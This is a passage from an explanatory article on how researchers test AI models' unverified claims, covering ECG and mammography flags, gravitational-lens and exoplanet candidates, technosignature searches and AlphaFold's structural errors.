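General ill health explains part of the difference. A *hazard ratio* is roughly one group's risk at any given moment divided by another's. The flag's hazard ratio for a major event was 2.52, which fell to 1.71 after the researchers adjusted for age, kidney disease, diabetes, cancer and several other factors. Chronic kidney disease alone had an adjusted ratio of 1.93. The researchers couldn't account for how severe each illness was, so a fuller adjustment might have lowered the flag's ratio further.

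Alrumayh and colleagues also compared all 255 false positives with the 653 true negatives and with the patients whose weak hearts the model had detected or missed. They report no significant difference among the four groups in major events or deaths, which is hard to reconcile with the large differences in the table.

### Five diagnoses from similar tracings

If a model detects a particular disease early, it should flag people with that disease, not just anyone with an unhealthy heart. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive clinical application analysis of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms*, trained five models at a hospital in Taipei, each to detect a different heart valve disease from an ECG. One was for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart for the rest of the body. The other four covered leaks, one model for each of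 the heart's four valves.

The five models' predictions were more strongly correlated with each other (0.584 to 0.836) than the diseases themselves were (0.057 to 0.486), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. All five models tended to flag tracings with the same abnormalities, such as an irregular heartbeat or signs of a thickened heart wall.

In the main test group, only about 2% of the people flagged for aortic stenosis from their ECG alone had a moderate or severe case, so a flag was weak evidence of the disease. But more than half of the false positives had some significant abnormality on their heart scan, and 41.5% had moderate or severe disease of another valve. They were also 8.7 times as likely as unflagged people to have a low ejection fraction.

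Lin and colleagues then followed patients who didn't have the disease in question at first. After three years, 4.6% of those flagged for aortic stenosis had developed it, compared with 1.0% of those not flagged. After nine years, the figures were 17.4% and 7.6%, so the ratio fell from more than four to just over two. The ratios for the four kinds of leak also fell. We would expect this if some of the flagged patients were close to the threshold from the start, which is plausible because the researchers counted mild disease as "no disease".

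The researchers compared each flag only with its own disease, so we can't tell whether a flag for aortic stenosis predicted that disease better than, say, a flag for a leaking mitral valve did. If it did, the results would be better evidence of early detection.

The follow-up also included only patients who had at least two heart scans, and doctors have more reason to repeat a scan when they are worried about a patient. Among patients the model had not flagged for a leaking mitral valve, 46% had a moderate or severe leak within nine years, compared with about 11% of the original test group at their first scan. The ratios between flagged and unflagged patients may still be informative, but the absolute risks can't apply to people in general.

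### Cancers that appear between mammograms

Breast screening allows a more precise check, because a tissue sample can show whether a cancer is present and exactly where. Researchers are especially interested in *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a screening that found no cancer but before the next one is due. They can run AI on the earlier mammogram to see whether the AI would have flagged it.

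Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, used AI to score about a million past mammograms from Norway's national program. The 3% with the highest scores included 344 of the 1,812 interval cancers (19%), about six times as many as expected by chance. In 226 of the 344 cases, both radiologists who originally read the mammogram had scored it negative.

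But most high scores did not precede a diagnosis. The top 3% of scores covers about 30,500 mammograms, and the original screening found cancer in 4,871 of them. Of the remaining 25,600 or so, 344 (1.3%) were followed by an interval cancer, which is about seven times the rate among all mammograms where screening had found no cancer. Some of the other women may have had cancers that the next screening found.

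A high score before a diagnosis also doesn't show that the AI detected something a radiologist couldn't have seen. In the Swiss study *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues asked three radiologists to re-read the mammograms that preceded 119 interval cancers, mixed with 90 normal mammograms. The radiologists weren't told where the cancers had arisen. They found something that warranted further tests in 37 of the 119.

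The AI gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 19 of the 37 (51.4%) but only 11 of the 82 (13.4%). The figure for women without breast cancer was also 13.4%, so at this threshold the AI was no more likely to flag a cancer that radiologists couldn't see than a healthy woman. Subelack and colleagues present the 11 high scores as a sign that AI could improve screening, but this comparison doesn't support that. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the figure for healthy women came from the manufacturer's data and the 95% confidence interval around 11 of 82 runs from about 8% to 22%.

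### Did the AI mark the right place?

A mammogram can get a high score for the wrong reason, for example if the AI reacts to a harmless scar in one breast while a cancer grows in the other. Many programs also mark suspicious-looking areas, so researchers can check whether the marks match the site of the later cancer.

Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, made this check for 46 interval cancers in Bergen. The AI's highest-scoring mark was in the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11, and the other 19 mammograms scored too low to have a mark. Three radiologists who knew where each cancer had arisen, but hadn't seen the AI's marks, then looked for signs of it on the earlier mammogram:

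| What the radiologists saw at the cancer site | Cancers | Correctly marked by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| An obvious sign | 8 | 5 |
| A subtle sign | 10 | 5 |
| Something non-specific | 9 | 5 |
| Nothing that warranted further tests | 19 | 1 |

Seven of the 19 cancers in the last row had scores high enough for a mark, but six of the marks were in the wrong place. The scores alone would have suggested that the AI detected seven cancers that radiologists couldn't see, but it had located only one. Moshina and colleagues cite an earlier study with a better result, in which a previous version of the software correctly marked 37 cancers that radiologists couldn't see, among 120 interval cancers with the top score.

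The AI located even fewer cancers in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026), a study of 24,427 mammograms at Johns Hopkins University. Of 18 interval cancers, it had marked the site of the later cancer in 3 and a different region in 7, and had given the other 8 mammograms a low score. If we counted scores alone, 10 of the 18 would count as detected. But the AI also gave an intermediate or elevated score to 38% of the mammograms without cancer, so we would expect it to give such scores to about seven of the 18 by chance.

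The result of 3 in 18 probably understates what the software can detect. The radiologists had the AI's marks when they first read these mammograms. A convincing mark on a cancer would probably have led to further tests, and the cancer would then have counted as found at screening. MRI found nine of the 18, and it can show cancers that a mammogram doesn't. Radiologists didn't call back the three women whose cancers the AI marked correctly. All three cases had intermediate scores, which were also common in women without cancer.

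Mammograms taken several years before a diagnosis provide better evidence of early detection. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, studied 281 Norwegian women whose cancers were found at screening after two earlier rounds had found none. One AI model put 43 of these women in the top 10% of scores in both earlier rounds, and a second model put 47 there. On mammograms from four years before the diagnosis, the first model's marks matched the site of the later cancer in 26 of its 43 cases (60%), and the second model's in 27 of its 47 (57%).

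Even knowing where to look, radiologists saw nothing at about half of the correctly marked sites and only non-specific signs at most of the others. A mark placed at random would seldom fall inside the boundary of a later cancer, so luck probably doesn't explain the correct marks. But the percentages apply only to women who had high scores in both earlier rounds. The correct marks amount to 9% or 10% of all 281 cancers, although the researchers didn't check the marks of women with only one high score.

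A correct mark also doesn't prove that a cancer was already there, since nobody had taken a tissue sample at the time. The AI may have marked an area where a cancer was more likely to develop. In 12 of the 61 cases that at least one model selected, the only visible sign four years earlier was calcifications, small calcium deposits that are usually harmless but can accompany cancer.

Comparing a woman's two breasts helps separate local signs of cancer from her general risk, because her age and family history are the same for both. In *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection*, Gjesvik, Moshina and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for 116,495 women over three consecutive screening rounds, two years apart. The table shows mean AI scores out of 100 for the 1,265 women whose cancer was found in the third round and for women who stayed free of cancer.

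| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast that developed cancer | 19.2 | 30.8 | 82.7 |
| The same woman's other breast | 9.5 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| Women without cancer | 7.1 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

In the first round, the breast that later developed cancer scored about 12 points higher than the breasts of women without cancer. The other breast scored only about 2 points higher, so general risk explains little of the difference. An ECG model that gives one result for the whole heart doesn't allow a similar comparison.

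Individual scores still predicted cancer poorly so far ahead. Half of the breasts that later developed cancer scored 3.7 or less in the first round. Of the 922 women with scores in the top 1% in that round, 73 (about 8%) developed cancer during the study, counting interval cancers.

### High scores in women who stayed free of cancer

Examining false alarms can show what the AI was reacting to. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, the same Norwegian group (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) examined 120 mammograms that the same two AI models had both placed in the top 5%. The women had no cancer diagnosis during up to six years of follow-up, so both models had made the same errors.

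About 70% of the false alarms were marks on calcifications alone, compared with 25% in 120 high-scoring mammograms that did show cancer. Star-shaped masses accounted for 29% of the cancers but none of the false alarms. A radiologist therefore has more reason to believe a mark on a star-shaped mass than one on calcifications, even if the scores are equally high.

Older mammograms also helped the reviewers, who judged 56 of 60 mammograms clearly negative when they could compare them with earlier ones. Without earlier ones, they judged only 35 of 60 clearly negative and most of the rest "probably benign", even though they knew that none of the women had cancer. A spot that hasn't changed for years is less worrying than a new one, but these AI models couldn't compare mammograms over time.

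### Disputed findings on CT scans

Sometimes a hospital can check an AI's claim straight away. *Cross-Check QA* (Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood, 2023) describes a routine audit of more than 111,000 CT scans. The system sent a scan for review if the AI had flagged something, the radiologist's report was negative and nobody had viewed the AI's output. This happened 46 times, and the reviewers upheld the AI's finding in 26 cases (57%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 70%.

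This success rate is much higher than in the mammography studies, but it measures how often reviewers judged a finding to be present on the scan, not how often disease later appeared. The 46 cases also exclude disagreements in which a radiologist looked at the AI's output and rejected it, since those would not have triggered a review. So the audit shows that AI can catch oversights, but not how often it is right when a radiologist has considered its claim and disagreed.

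### When later outcomes mislead

A disease that appears later may not have existed when the model made its claim. In Bergen, 17 of the 19 cancers that the radiologists couldn't see in hindsight were found more than a year after the screening. The invasive ones were all of intermediate or high grade, and Moshina and colleagues think most were fast-growing tumors not visible at the time. If an AI had given one of these women a high score, the later diagnosis would have seemed to prove it right even if there had been nothing to detect. A shorter follow-up would exclude more of these new cancers, but also slow-growing ones that the AI had really found.

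Hindsight can make it seem that a cancer was visible all along. A radiologist who knows where a tumor arose may see significance in a faint shadow that they would dismiss in routine screening. Moshina and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies in which the share of interval cancers classed as missed ranged from 4% to 40%, depending on how researchers re-read the mammograms. Subelack and colleagues reduced this problem by hiding the cancer sites and including normal mammograms.

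A flag can also appear accurate because doctors act on it. Suppose that 10% of flagged patients and 10% of unflagged patients develop a weak heart without symptoms, so the flag is worthless. If doctors rescan 60% of the flagged patients but only 20% of the others, they will find weak hearts in 6% of the first group and 2% of the second. In the medical records, flagged patients will then appear to have three times the risk. To avoid this, researchers can hide the flags from the doctors or scan both groups on the same schedule.

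A tissue sample can confirm a cancer, but it can't show whether finding it helped the patient. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms in the patient's lifetime, and finding one is called *overdiagnosis*. If an AI marks such a cancer and doctors take a sample, the result will confirm the mark, but the patient may then have treatment she didn't need. If nobody takes a sample, she may stay well for life, and the correct mark will count as a false alarm.

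## How do astronomers test objects that only the model found?

An astronomer who doubts a model's claim can point another telescope at the object, because most planets and galaxies barely change in a human lifetime, whatever anyone predicts about them. In medicine, a disease can begin after a model flags the patient, and doctors who see the flag may order tests they would otherwise have skipped. Astronomers rarely face either problem, but models now find candidates much faster than telescopes can check them.

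### Why a new observation counts for more

Some of the most numerous candidates are *gravitational lenses*. A lens is a massive galaxy whose gravity bends the light of a galaxy behind it, so that the more distant galaxy appears as an arc, a ring or several images. Fewer than one galaxy in a thousand acts as a strong lens, and ring galaxies and faint spiral arms can look much like lensed images.

A neural network usually picks a candidate out of millions of images, and people then grade the same image. Next, researchers may test whether gravity could produce the arcs they see. These steps all use the same data. The decisive step is usually a *spectrum*, which spreads light out by wavelength and shows how far the expansion of the universe has stretched it (its *redshift*). An arc with a higher redshift than the galaxy lies behind it, while an arc with the same redshift is probably part of the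 galaxy.

An example with invented numbers shows why the spectrum matters so much. Suppose 50 of 100 candidates are lenses and the other 50 are ring galaxies. Graders accept 95% of the lenses but also 60% of the ring galaxies, because the two look alike. About 78 candidates pass, and 61% of them are lenses. A second panel would accept many of the same ring galaxies because it would see the same misleading rings. A new picture from the same camera would remove some random noise, but the rings would still be there.

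Suppose astronomers take spectra of all 100 instead. They measure two different redshifts for 70% of the lenses and, through some error, for 2% of the ring galaxies. Of the 36 candidates that pass, 35 (97%) are lenses. The spectra miss more lenses than the graders do, but a positive result is much stronger evidence, because a ring galaxy that looks like a lens is not particularly likely to produce a spectrum that seems to show two redshifts.

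### Validated planets and confirmed planets

For planets, astronomers have separate words for these two levels of evidence. The fraction of a star's light that an object blocks during a transit shows how large the object is compared with the star, but not how heavy it is. To *confirm* a planet, astronomers traditionally measure its mass. The planet's gravity pulls the star back and forth, which shifts the lines in the star's spectrum, and a heavier planet shifts them more.

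This takes many observations, and many stars are too faint for it. An alternative is *statistical validation*, in which researchers calculate the probability that something other than a planet, such as a pair of eclipsing stars, produced the dips. They call the planet validated if that probability is below a threshold, typically 1% or 0.1%. The calculation usually needs only one spectrum and one sharp image in addition to the record of the star's brightness.

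*ExoMiner* (2021) describes a neural network that validated 301 planets in this way. Its designers modelled it on how experts examine a signal, so it uses the results of the same diagnostic tests. They applied it to 1,922 Kepler signals that still needed follow-up. If each of the 301 had a 1% chance of being something else, we would expect about three to be false.

Researchers use different limits for the probability that a signal is a false positive. *Identifying Exoplanets with Deep Learning* (2025) describes another classifier for Kepler signals and lists 13 validated planets, three of them new. Its limit is 5%, and eight of the 13 would fail a 1% limit. The 13 probabilities add up to about 0.3, so if they are right, the list probably contains no false positives.

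### Three validated planets that were stars

The probabilities are not always right. In 2016, Crossfield and colleagues validated more planets from K2, the Kepler telescope's second mission. Shporer, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Three statistically validated K2 transiting warm Jupiter exoplanets confirmed as low-mass stars*, then measured the masses of three of them:

| Object | Stated chance that it was not a planet | Measured mass | Main source of the error |
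|---|---|---|---|
| K2-51 | about 1 in 1,000 | 153 Jupiters | Size of the main star |
| K2-67 | about 1 in 1,000 | 169 Jupiters | Size of the main star |
| K2-76 | about 1 in 10,000 | 99 Jupiters | A star no larger than a planet |

The measurements left little doubt, because the main stars were moving back and forth at roughly 9 to 13 kilometers per second, and a planet of Jupiter's mass in the same orbits would have moved them at less than 0.1. Eleven spectra from a telescope with a mirror only 1.5 meters wide were enough to establish this for K2-51.

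For the first two objects, the researchers wrongly assumed they knew the size of the main star. Poor brightness measurements, with error margins that were too narrow, had made both stars seem 20% smaller than they were. A transit gives only the ratio of the companion's size to the star's, so the companions seemed too small as well. K2-51's companion is about 1.7 times as wide as Jupiter, but an estimate 30% too low made it seem about 1.2 times as wide, an ordinary size for a giant planet.

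The search for a second dip also relied on a false assumption. A small star gives off light, so the total brightness drops slightly when the small star passes behind the main one. Crossfield and colleagues had looked for this second dip at every point in the orbit, but they assumed it would last as long as the first. On the stretched orbits of these three objects, it should last about 1.7 times as long for two and 0.67 times as long for the third. When Shporer and colleagues dropped the assumption, they found a likely second dip for K2-67, at least ten times deeper than a planet would cause.

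K2-76 is a harder case, because its companion is a star only 0.89 times as wide as Jupiter. Crossfield and colleagues had put its orbital period at twice the true value, which may have affected their calculation. But even with perfect transit data, it would have been hard to tell a star of this size from a giant planet. One of the three new planets in the 2025 list is 9.3 times as wide as Earth, nearly as wide as K2-76's companion (about 10 times), so its size alone is weak evidence that it is a planet.

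A stated chance of 1 in 10,000 therefore assumes that the inputs and the list of alternatives are right. For Kepler-452b, astronomers had left out the possibility of noise. In the three reversals, the dips were real, but astronomers were wrong about what caused them. These reversals don't give an error rate for validated planets in general, because Shporer and colleagues were studying giant planets on fairly long orbits, where validation is weakest. Small planets are much harder to confuse with stars.

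### How consistent are the people who grade lenses?

Lens searches rely heavily on expert graders to decide which candidates get time on a large telescope. Rojas, Collett and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of human expert visual inspection*, tested 55 graders, mostly professional astronomers and students, on 1,489 images from a ground-based survey. The images included simulated lenses, known lenses, galaxies that were almost certainly not lenses, and the candidates a neural network ranked highest. Graders chose between "certain lens", "probable lens", "probably not a lens" and "very unlikely".

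The researchers showed 105 of the images twice. Graders gave the same answer 73% of the time, changed it by one step 25% of the time, and changed it by more than one step about 2% of the time. They were least consistent on doubtful cases, repeating the two middle answers only about three-fifths of the time.

Graders disagreed with each other more than they disagreed with themselves when grading the same image again. Some recognized about 60% of the lenses while making few false claims, and more pessimistic graders recognized half as many. Seniority, years of experience and confidence didn't predict who would do well. On a scale from 0 to 1, a random pair's score for a borderline image typically differed by 0.17 from the average of all graders. It took a team of six to bring this difference below 0.1.

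As a group, the graders rarely accepted a false lens. No image labelled as a non-lens had an average score above 0.3, but the researchers hadn't deliberately included ring galaxies or spirals, the most common lookalikes. The graders' rejections were less reliable. The test included 11 lenses that astronomers had already confirmed with spectra and that are clear in Hubble Space Telescope images. In the blurrier survey images, the graders mostly called these non-lenses, while the neural network gave some of them high scores.

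The network also recognized about 1.6 times as many simulated lenses as the graders did, mainly ones with small rings. It had trained on simulations made the same way, so that comparison favors it. The 11 real lenses are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a network can correctly identify a lens that dozens of experts would reject from the same picture.

### Euclid's fifteen thousand candidates

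The European space telescope Euclid takes sharper pictures than ground-based telescopes and covers far more sky than Hubble. Two searches of its images each used five neural networks, followed by volunteers and then experts. *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine A* (Walmsley, Holloway and colleagues, 2025) reports the first search, and *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* (Lines, Holloway and colleagues, November 2026) reports the second.

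| | 2025 search | 2026 search |
|---|---|---|
| Objects scored by the networks | 1.09 million | 68 million |
| Candidates graded by experts | 7,362 | 26,662 |
| Grade A ("sure" or "confident" lens) | 250 | 6,073 |
| Grade B ("probable" lens) | 247 | 8,999 |
| Share with grade A or B | 7% | 57% |

Of the other candidates in 2026, the experts graded 9,010 as possible lenses and rejected 2,580. For two of the networks, they rejected none of the 1,000 highest-scoring objects.

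The networks had improved, but the two shares aren't directly comparable. In 2025 the experts saw the top thousand candidates from every network, however well it performed. In 2026 they had time for only 0.04% of the objects, so a candidate needed a very high score to reach them. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, explain that most of the networks had also learned from the experts, by training on lenses and non-lenses from the earlier search. Some of the agreement between networks and experts may therefore reflect shared mistakes. The team corrected for graders who were habitually generous or strict, but that doesn't remove mistakes that all the graders made.

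Researchers can partly check a candidate by fitting a physical model of the lens to the same image. Software subtracts the light of the nearer galaxy and works out what arrangement of mass and background light would produce the arcs. A strong lens should produce more than one image of the source, so researchers look for a faint *counter-image* on the other side of the galaxy. In the 2025 search, the software successfully fitted 374 of the 488 candidates it tried. The fits revealed a hidden counter-image in 60 cases and led the researchers to decide that 59 of the 374 weren't lenses, including seven that had been grade A.

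The same check raised fewer doubts in 2026. Even when only half of the reviewers had to agree, the models cast doubt on 0.4% of grade A candidates and 4.8% of grade B. But the reviewers often disagreed about whether a model had worked, and Lines and colleagues caution that a successful model "corroborates rather than proves" that an object is a lens.

### How many have spectra confirmed?

Almost none of the 2026 candidates have the spectra that would settle the question. An existing survey by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) supplied both redshifts for 20 of the 24,082 candidates that the experts hadn't rejected, and only the nearer galaxy's redshift for another 351.

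These few spectra revealed probable grading errors in both directions. Three of the 20 were grade C, and the redshifts of two of those are almost conclusive evidence of a lens. New spectra of 12 candidates included a grade A object whose arc seems to have the same redshift as the galaxy, which suggests that it isn't a lens. That result isn't certain, because the atmosphere may have blurred some of the galaxy's light into the measurement of the arc.

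Two different redshifts rule out a ring galaxy, but they don't always prove strong lensing. The distant galaxy could lie slightly to one side of the nearer one, whose gravity would distort its image without splitting it. In such cases, a counter-image is better evidence.

Spectra often fail to show whether a candidate is a lens. *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine B* (Rojas, Collett and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 top candidates that experts found in early Euclid images without a network's help. Spectra taken at Palomar in California confirmed five. The other seven may still be lenses, because the distant galaxy's light can be too faint to measure, or its most useful features can fall outside the instrument's range.

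Astronomers have done more follow-up on candidates that neural networks found in older ground-based images. *DESI Strong Lens Foundry IV* (Lin, Toro Bertolla and colleagues, 2025) reports observations of 76 of them with MUSE, a spectrograph on the Very Large Telescope in Chile. *DESI Strong Lens Foundry II* (2025) reports DESI spectra of 73 candidates, and *DESI Strong Lens Foundry I* (2025) reports Hubble images of 51.

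| New observation | Candidates | Lens | Not a lens | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE spectra | 76 | 55 | 6 | 15 |
| DESI spectra | 73 | 20 | 4 | 49 |
| Hubble images | 51 | 51 | 0 | 0 |

Hubble's result was perfect partly because the researchers had chosen some of their most promising candidates. The spectra are harder to interpret because some cases are undecided. Among the settled cases, 90% of the MUSE candidates and 83% of the DESI candidates were lenses. With the undecided cases included, the true share could be anywhere from 72% to 92% for MUSE and from 27% to 95% for DESI. The settled cases may also be unrepresentative, because a bright arc is easier both to recognize and to measure.

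Euclid's candidates will soon have many more spectra. *NISP spectroscopy of gravitational arcs and multiple images* (2026) shows that Euclid's own spectrograph can measure some redshifts, but it has done so for only four lensed sources so far. *Strong gravitational lensing with Euclid* (2026) describes a campaign, now under way, to observe 10,000 of the lenses with the 4MOST instrument. The campaign covers only part of the range of brightness and distance, so its confirmation rate may not apply to the faintest candidates, where a network is most likely to have detected something the graders couldn't see.

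### Searching for the unexpected

Astronomers searching for gravitational lenses know which measurement would confirm one. Planning a test is harder when nobody has described the object in advance. *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Cutouts from the Hubble Legacy Archive* (2025) describes using a program called AnomalyMatch to search old Hubble images for anything unusual. The program learned from a small set of labelled images and gave every other image an anomaly score. The researchers then looked at the 5,000 images with the highest scores, about one in 20,000.

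The researchers used the scores only to decide which objects to look at first. The scores weren't probabilities, so a score near 1 didn't mean an object was almost certainly unusual. The researchers made an initial guess about each object from its shape, then searched astronomical databases for papers that could support or contradict it. In many cases they found none.

The lack of an earlier paper on an object suggests that it is new, but doesn't show whether the model's guess about what it is is correct. The object is visible in the image and will still be there next year, so astronomers usually only have to find out what it is. If researchers think it is a gravitational lens, for example, someone can take a spectrum to check.

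A radio signal may stop before anyone can check it. *A deep-learning search for technosignatures of 820 nearby stars* (Ma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) looked for *technosignatures*, which are signs of technology beyond Earth, such as artificial radio transmissions. The main alternative explanation is interference from our own transmitters. The search found several signals of interest, but none reappeared when astronomers observed the same stars again.

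How much this failure tells us depends on what kind of transmitter we have in mind. Let *q* be the chance that a second observation would detect a real transmitter, and *g* the chance that interference would produce a similar signal again. If nothing reappears, the odds that the first signal was real are multiplied by

(1 − *q*) / (1 − *g*).

Suppose interference almost never recurs in the same form, so *g* is close to 0. For a transmitter that is always on, *q* might be 95%, and one failed observation would divide the odds by 20. But a transmitter that sweeps its beam across the sky might point at us only 10% of the time. One failure would then reduce the odds by only 10%, and it would take 22 failures to divide them by 10.

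Failing to detect the signals again is strong evidence against a steady, powerful transmitter, but only weak evidence against an occasional one. It doesn't prove that interference caused the signals, though interference was the more likely explanation from the start, because human transmitters are common and nobody has confirmed an alien one. Even a repeat wouldn't have ruled out interference, since a satellite or a faulty device near the telescope can produce the same signal twice. Astronomers would want a second telescope, far from the first, to detect the signal from the same point in the sky.

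A claimed planet is easier to refute because it should cross its star at predictable times. If a model reports a planet that crosses its star every 30 days, astronomers can calculate when the star should next dim. If a sensitive telescope detects no dimming at that time, that is strong evidence against the claim. Astronomers can't run this test on a signal seen only once, because they don't know when it should recur.

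## How are protein models' claims checked when databases are incomplete?

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Most proteins fold into a particular shape and do a particular job in the cell, and AI models now predict both. Biologists can often check a predicted shape against existing measurements. Checking a predicted function usually requires a new experiment, and laboratories have tested the function of only a small share of known proteins.

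### Comparing a predicted shape with raw data

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence of amino acids. Researchers usually score it against the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 200,000 structures worked out from experiments. These structures serve as reference labels, but some contain mistakes. In X-ray crystallography, for example, researchers pass X-rays through a crystal of the protein, calculate a *density map* of where its electrons are, and fit the chain of amino acids into the map. Where the map is blurred, they have to judge how the chain fits, so when AlphaFold disagrees with a deposited structure, AlphaFold could be right.

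*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) tested this by going back to the X-ray data. Calculating a map usually requires a provisional structure, which can bias the map towards itself. The researchers started from AlphaFold's predictions and used nothing from the deposited structures, so any such bias should have helped AlphaFold. The maps weren't fully independent evidence, because the depositors had used the same X-ray data, but they didn't depend on the depositors' interpretation of it.

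The deposited structures fitted 102 high-quality maps much better than AlphaFold's predictions did. Their average correlation was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.56 for the predictions. Some of the predictions had the right local shape but were bent or had one section at the wrong angle. Correcting for this raised AlphaFold's average only to 0.67.

The researchers also examined side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the main chain and often do a protein's chemical work. In the parts that AlphaFold predicted with moderate or high confidence, 20% of side chains differed substantially from the deposited structure, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the map. The true error rate is probably between these figures, because some maps weren't clear enough to rule out either version. A protein can change shape slightly from one crystal to another, but between pairs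 of crystal structures of the same protein, only 6% of side chains differed and 2% were incompatible.

### What AlphaFold's confidence score caught and missed

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. Terwilliger and colleagues compared these scores with the distance between each amino acid's predicted and deposited positions. They measured distance in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a meter; two bonded carbon atoms are typically about 1.5 Å apart.

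| Confidence score | Median error | Share of errors over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystal structures of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

AlphaFold's confidence score is useful, but many large errors occurred where it was high. In this sample, 86% of amino acids scored above 90, so although only 10% of those had errors over 2 Å, they accounted for about two-thirds of all errors that large. One reason is that the score estimates local accuracy, so it can be high throughout two sections of a protein that AlphaFold has placed at the wrong angle to each other.

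Human proteins in general are harder to predict. Only 36% of their amino acids score above 90, and 42% score below 70, so a user who trusted only scores above 90 would have to ignore most of the predictions.

### When the deposited structure was wrong

AlphaFold has also exposed mistakes in the archive. In a *register error*, the depositors trace the chain's path correctly but place each amino acid one or more positions too far along. These errors are hard to notice because the overall shape looks right.

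In *Using deep-learning predictions reveals a large number of register errors*, Sánchez Rodríguez, Simpkin and colleagues (2024) searched 16,662 structures for register errors, in which a stretch of amino acids is shifted along the chain from its correct position. The structures were based on fairly blurred data, with a resolution of 3 to 5 Å. AlphaFold 2 predicted which amino acids should be close together, and a program flagged a possible error wherever shifting a stretch of at least five amino acids made the deposited structure match these predictions better. It excluded flags where AlphaFold's confidence was low or the predicted and deposited shapes were very different. About one structure in six had at least one flag, and removing duplicates left 4,606 distinct suspected errors.

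For 403 of these, the archive also held a sharper structure of the same protein, and in 350 cases (87%) the program raised no flag in it. AlphaFold had probably trained on many of the sharper structures, so its agreement with them isn't surprising. But the two deposited structures still contradict each other in those 350 cases, and the one with better data is more likely to be right. It is less certain that AlphaFold does as well on proteins that have no sharper structure to learn from.

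The researchers also replaced the suspect stretches with AlphaFold's version and compared both versions with the experimental maps. AlphaFold's version fit better in about 80% of cases. In one bacterial ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, correcting an 18-amino-acid stretch raised the local correlation with the map from 0.29 to 0.71.

A separate program that compares sequences directly with maps gave much less support, flagging only 90 of the 1,556 suspected errors it could have detected. The program is less sensitive when maps are blurrier, so its failure to flag an error is weak evidence that the structure is correct.

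Some structures that disagreed with AlphaFold's predictions were correct. In human calcineurin, part of the chain can take two different shapes, and "correcting" one to look like the other made the fit to the data worse. Two very high-resolution structures of a bacterial protein called FimH had different registers, and the data clearly supported both. A blood-thinning protein from ticks had the same register in two crystal structures and in two others determined by a different method, nuclear magnetic resonance, so AlphaFold was probably wrong, though it may have predicted another shape that the protein can take.

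Terwilliger and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues, but Terwilliger's group had selected high-quality maps, with which depositors are less likely to make errors. Sánchez Rodríguez's group chose blurred data and looked only for a mistake that is easy to make with such data. When a label is based on poor evidence, a model that disagrees with it is more likely to have found something the annotators missed.

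### Structure drawn where there is none

Many proteins have *intrinsically disordered regions*, which have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually predicts these as loose, stretched-out chains with low confidence, but sometimes it predicts a helix.

In *Fold or flop*, Sarti and Cazals (2026) compared AlphaFold's predictions with DisProt, a database of protein regions that experiments have shown to be disordered. They grouped 273 proteins without an experimental structure by how tightly AlphaFold had packed the amino acids. In the worst groups, AlphaFold had given a regular structure to as many as 80% of the disordered amino acids, mostly in long helices. Such helices often have confidence scores above 70. Standard quality checks miss them too, because many look for unusual angles between neighboring atoms, and a long, curved helix can have normal angles everywhere.

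Sarti and Cazals developed a score based on how many neighbors each amino acid has. In 3,711 (16%) of 23,393 predictions for human proteins, at least a tenth of the amino acids were rated confident by AlphaFold but implausible by the new score. These aren't confirmed errors. The researchers trained the score partly on their own rules about which shapes are implausible, and they say they couldn't measure its accuracy in the usual way because their labels were incomplete.

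A helix predicted in a disordered region may be real, because some regions fold only when they attach to another molecule. An experiment on the protein alone could miss such a helix. Piovesan, Monzon and Tosatto (2022), in *Intrinsic protein disorder and conditional folding in AlphaFoldDB*, found that AlphaFold's predictions were good at identifying both disordered regions and those that fold on binding.

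Testing a model on made-up sequences avoids this ambiguity. In *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures*, Pratt, Elliott and colleagues (2025) gave AlphaFold 2 sequences made by repeating random strings of amino acids. It often predicted with high confidence that they would fold into a coil called a β-solenoid. Some of these coils were implausible because they had charged amino acids stacked inside with nothing to balance the charge.

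AlphaFold 3 avoided this mistake but introduced another. It generates structures by gradually removing noise from random atomic positions, which can make a disordered region look ordered. According to the 2025 review *AlphaFold 3*, the invented parts often have confidence scores well below 50. Readers can therefore identify many of them by checking the score, but someone who looks only at the picture could be misled. *Spliceosomal Sm core assembly* reports that AlphaFold 3's developers greatly reduced the problem with additional training on disordered proteins.

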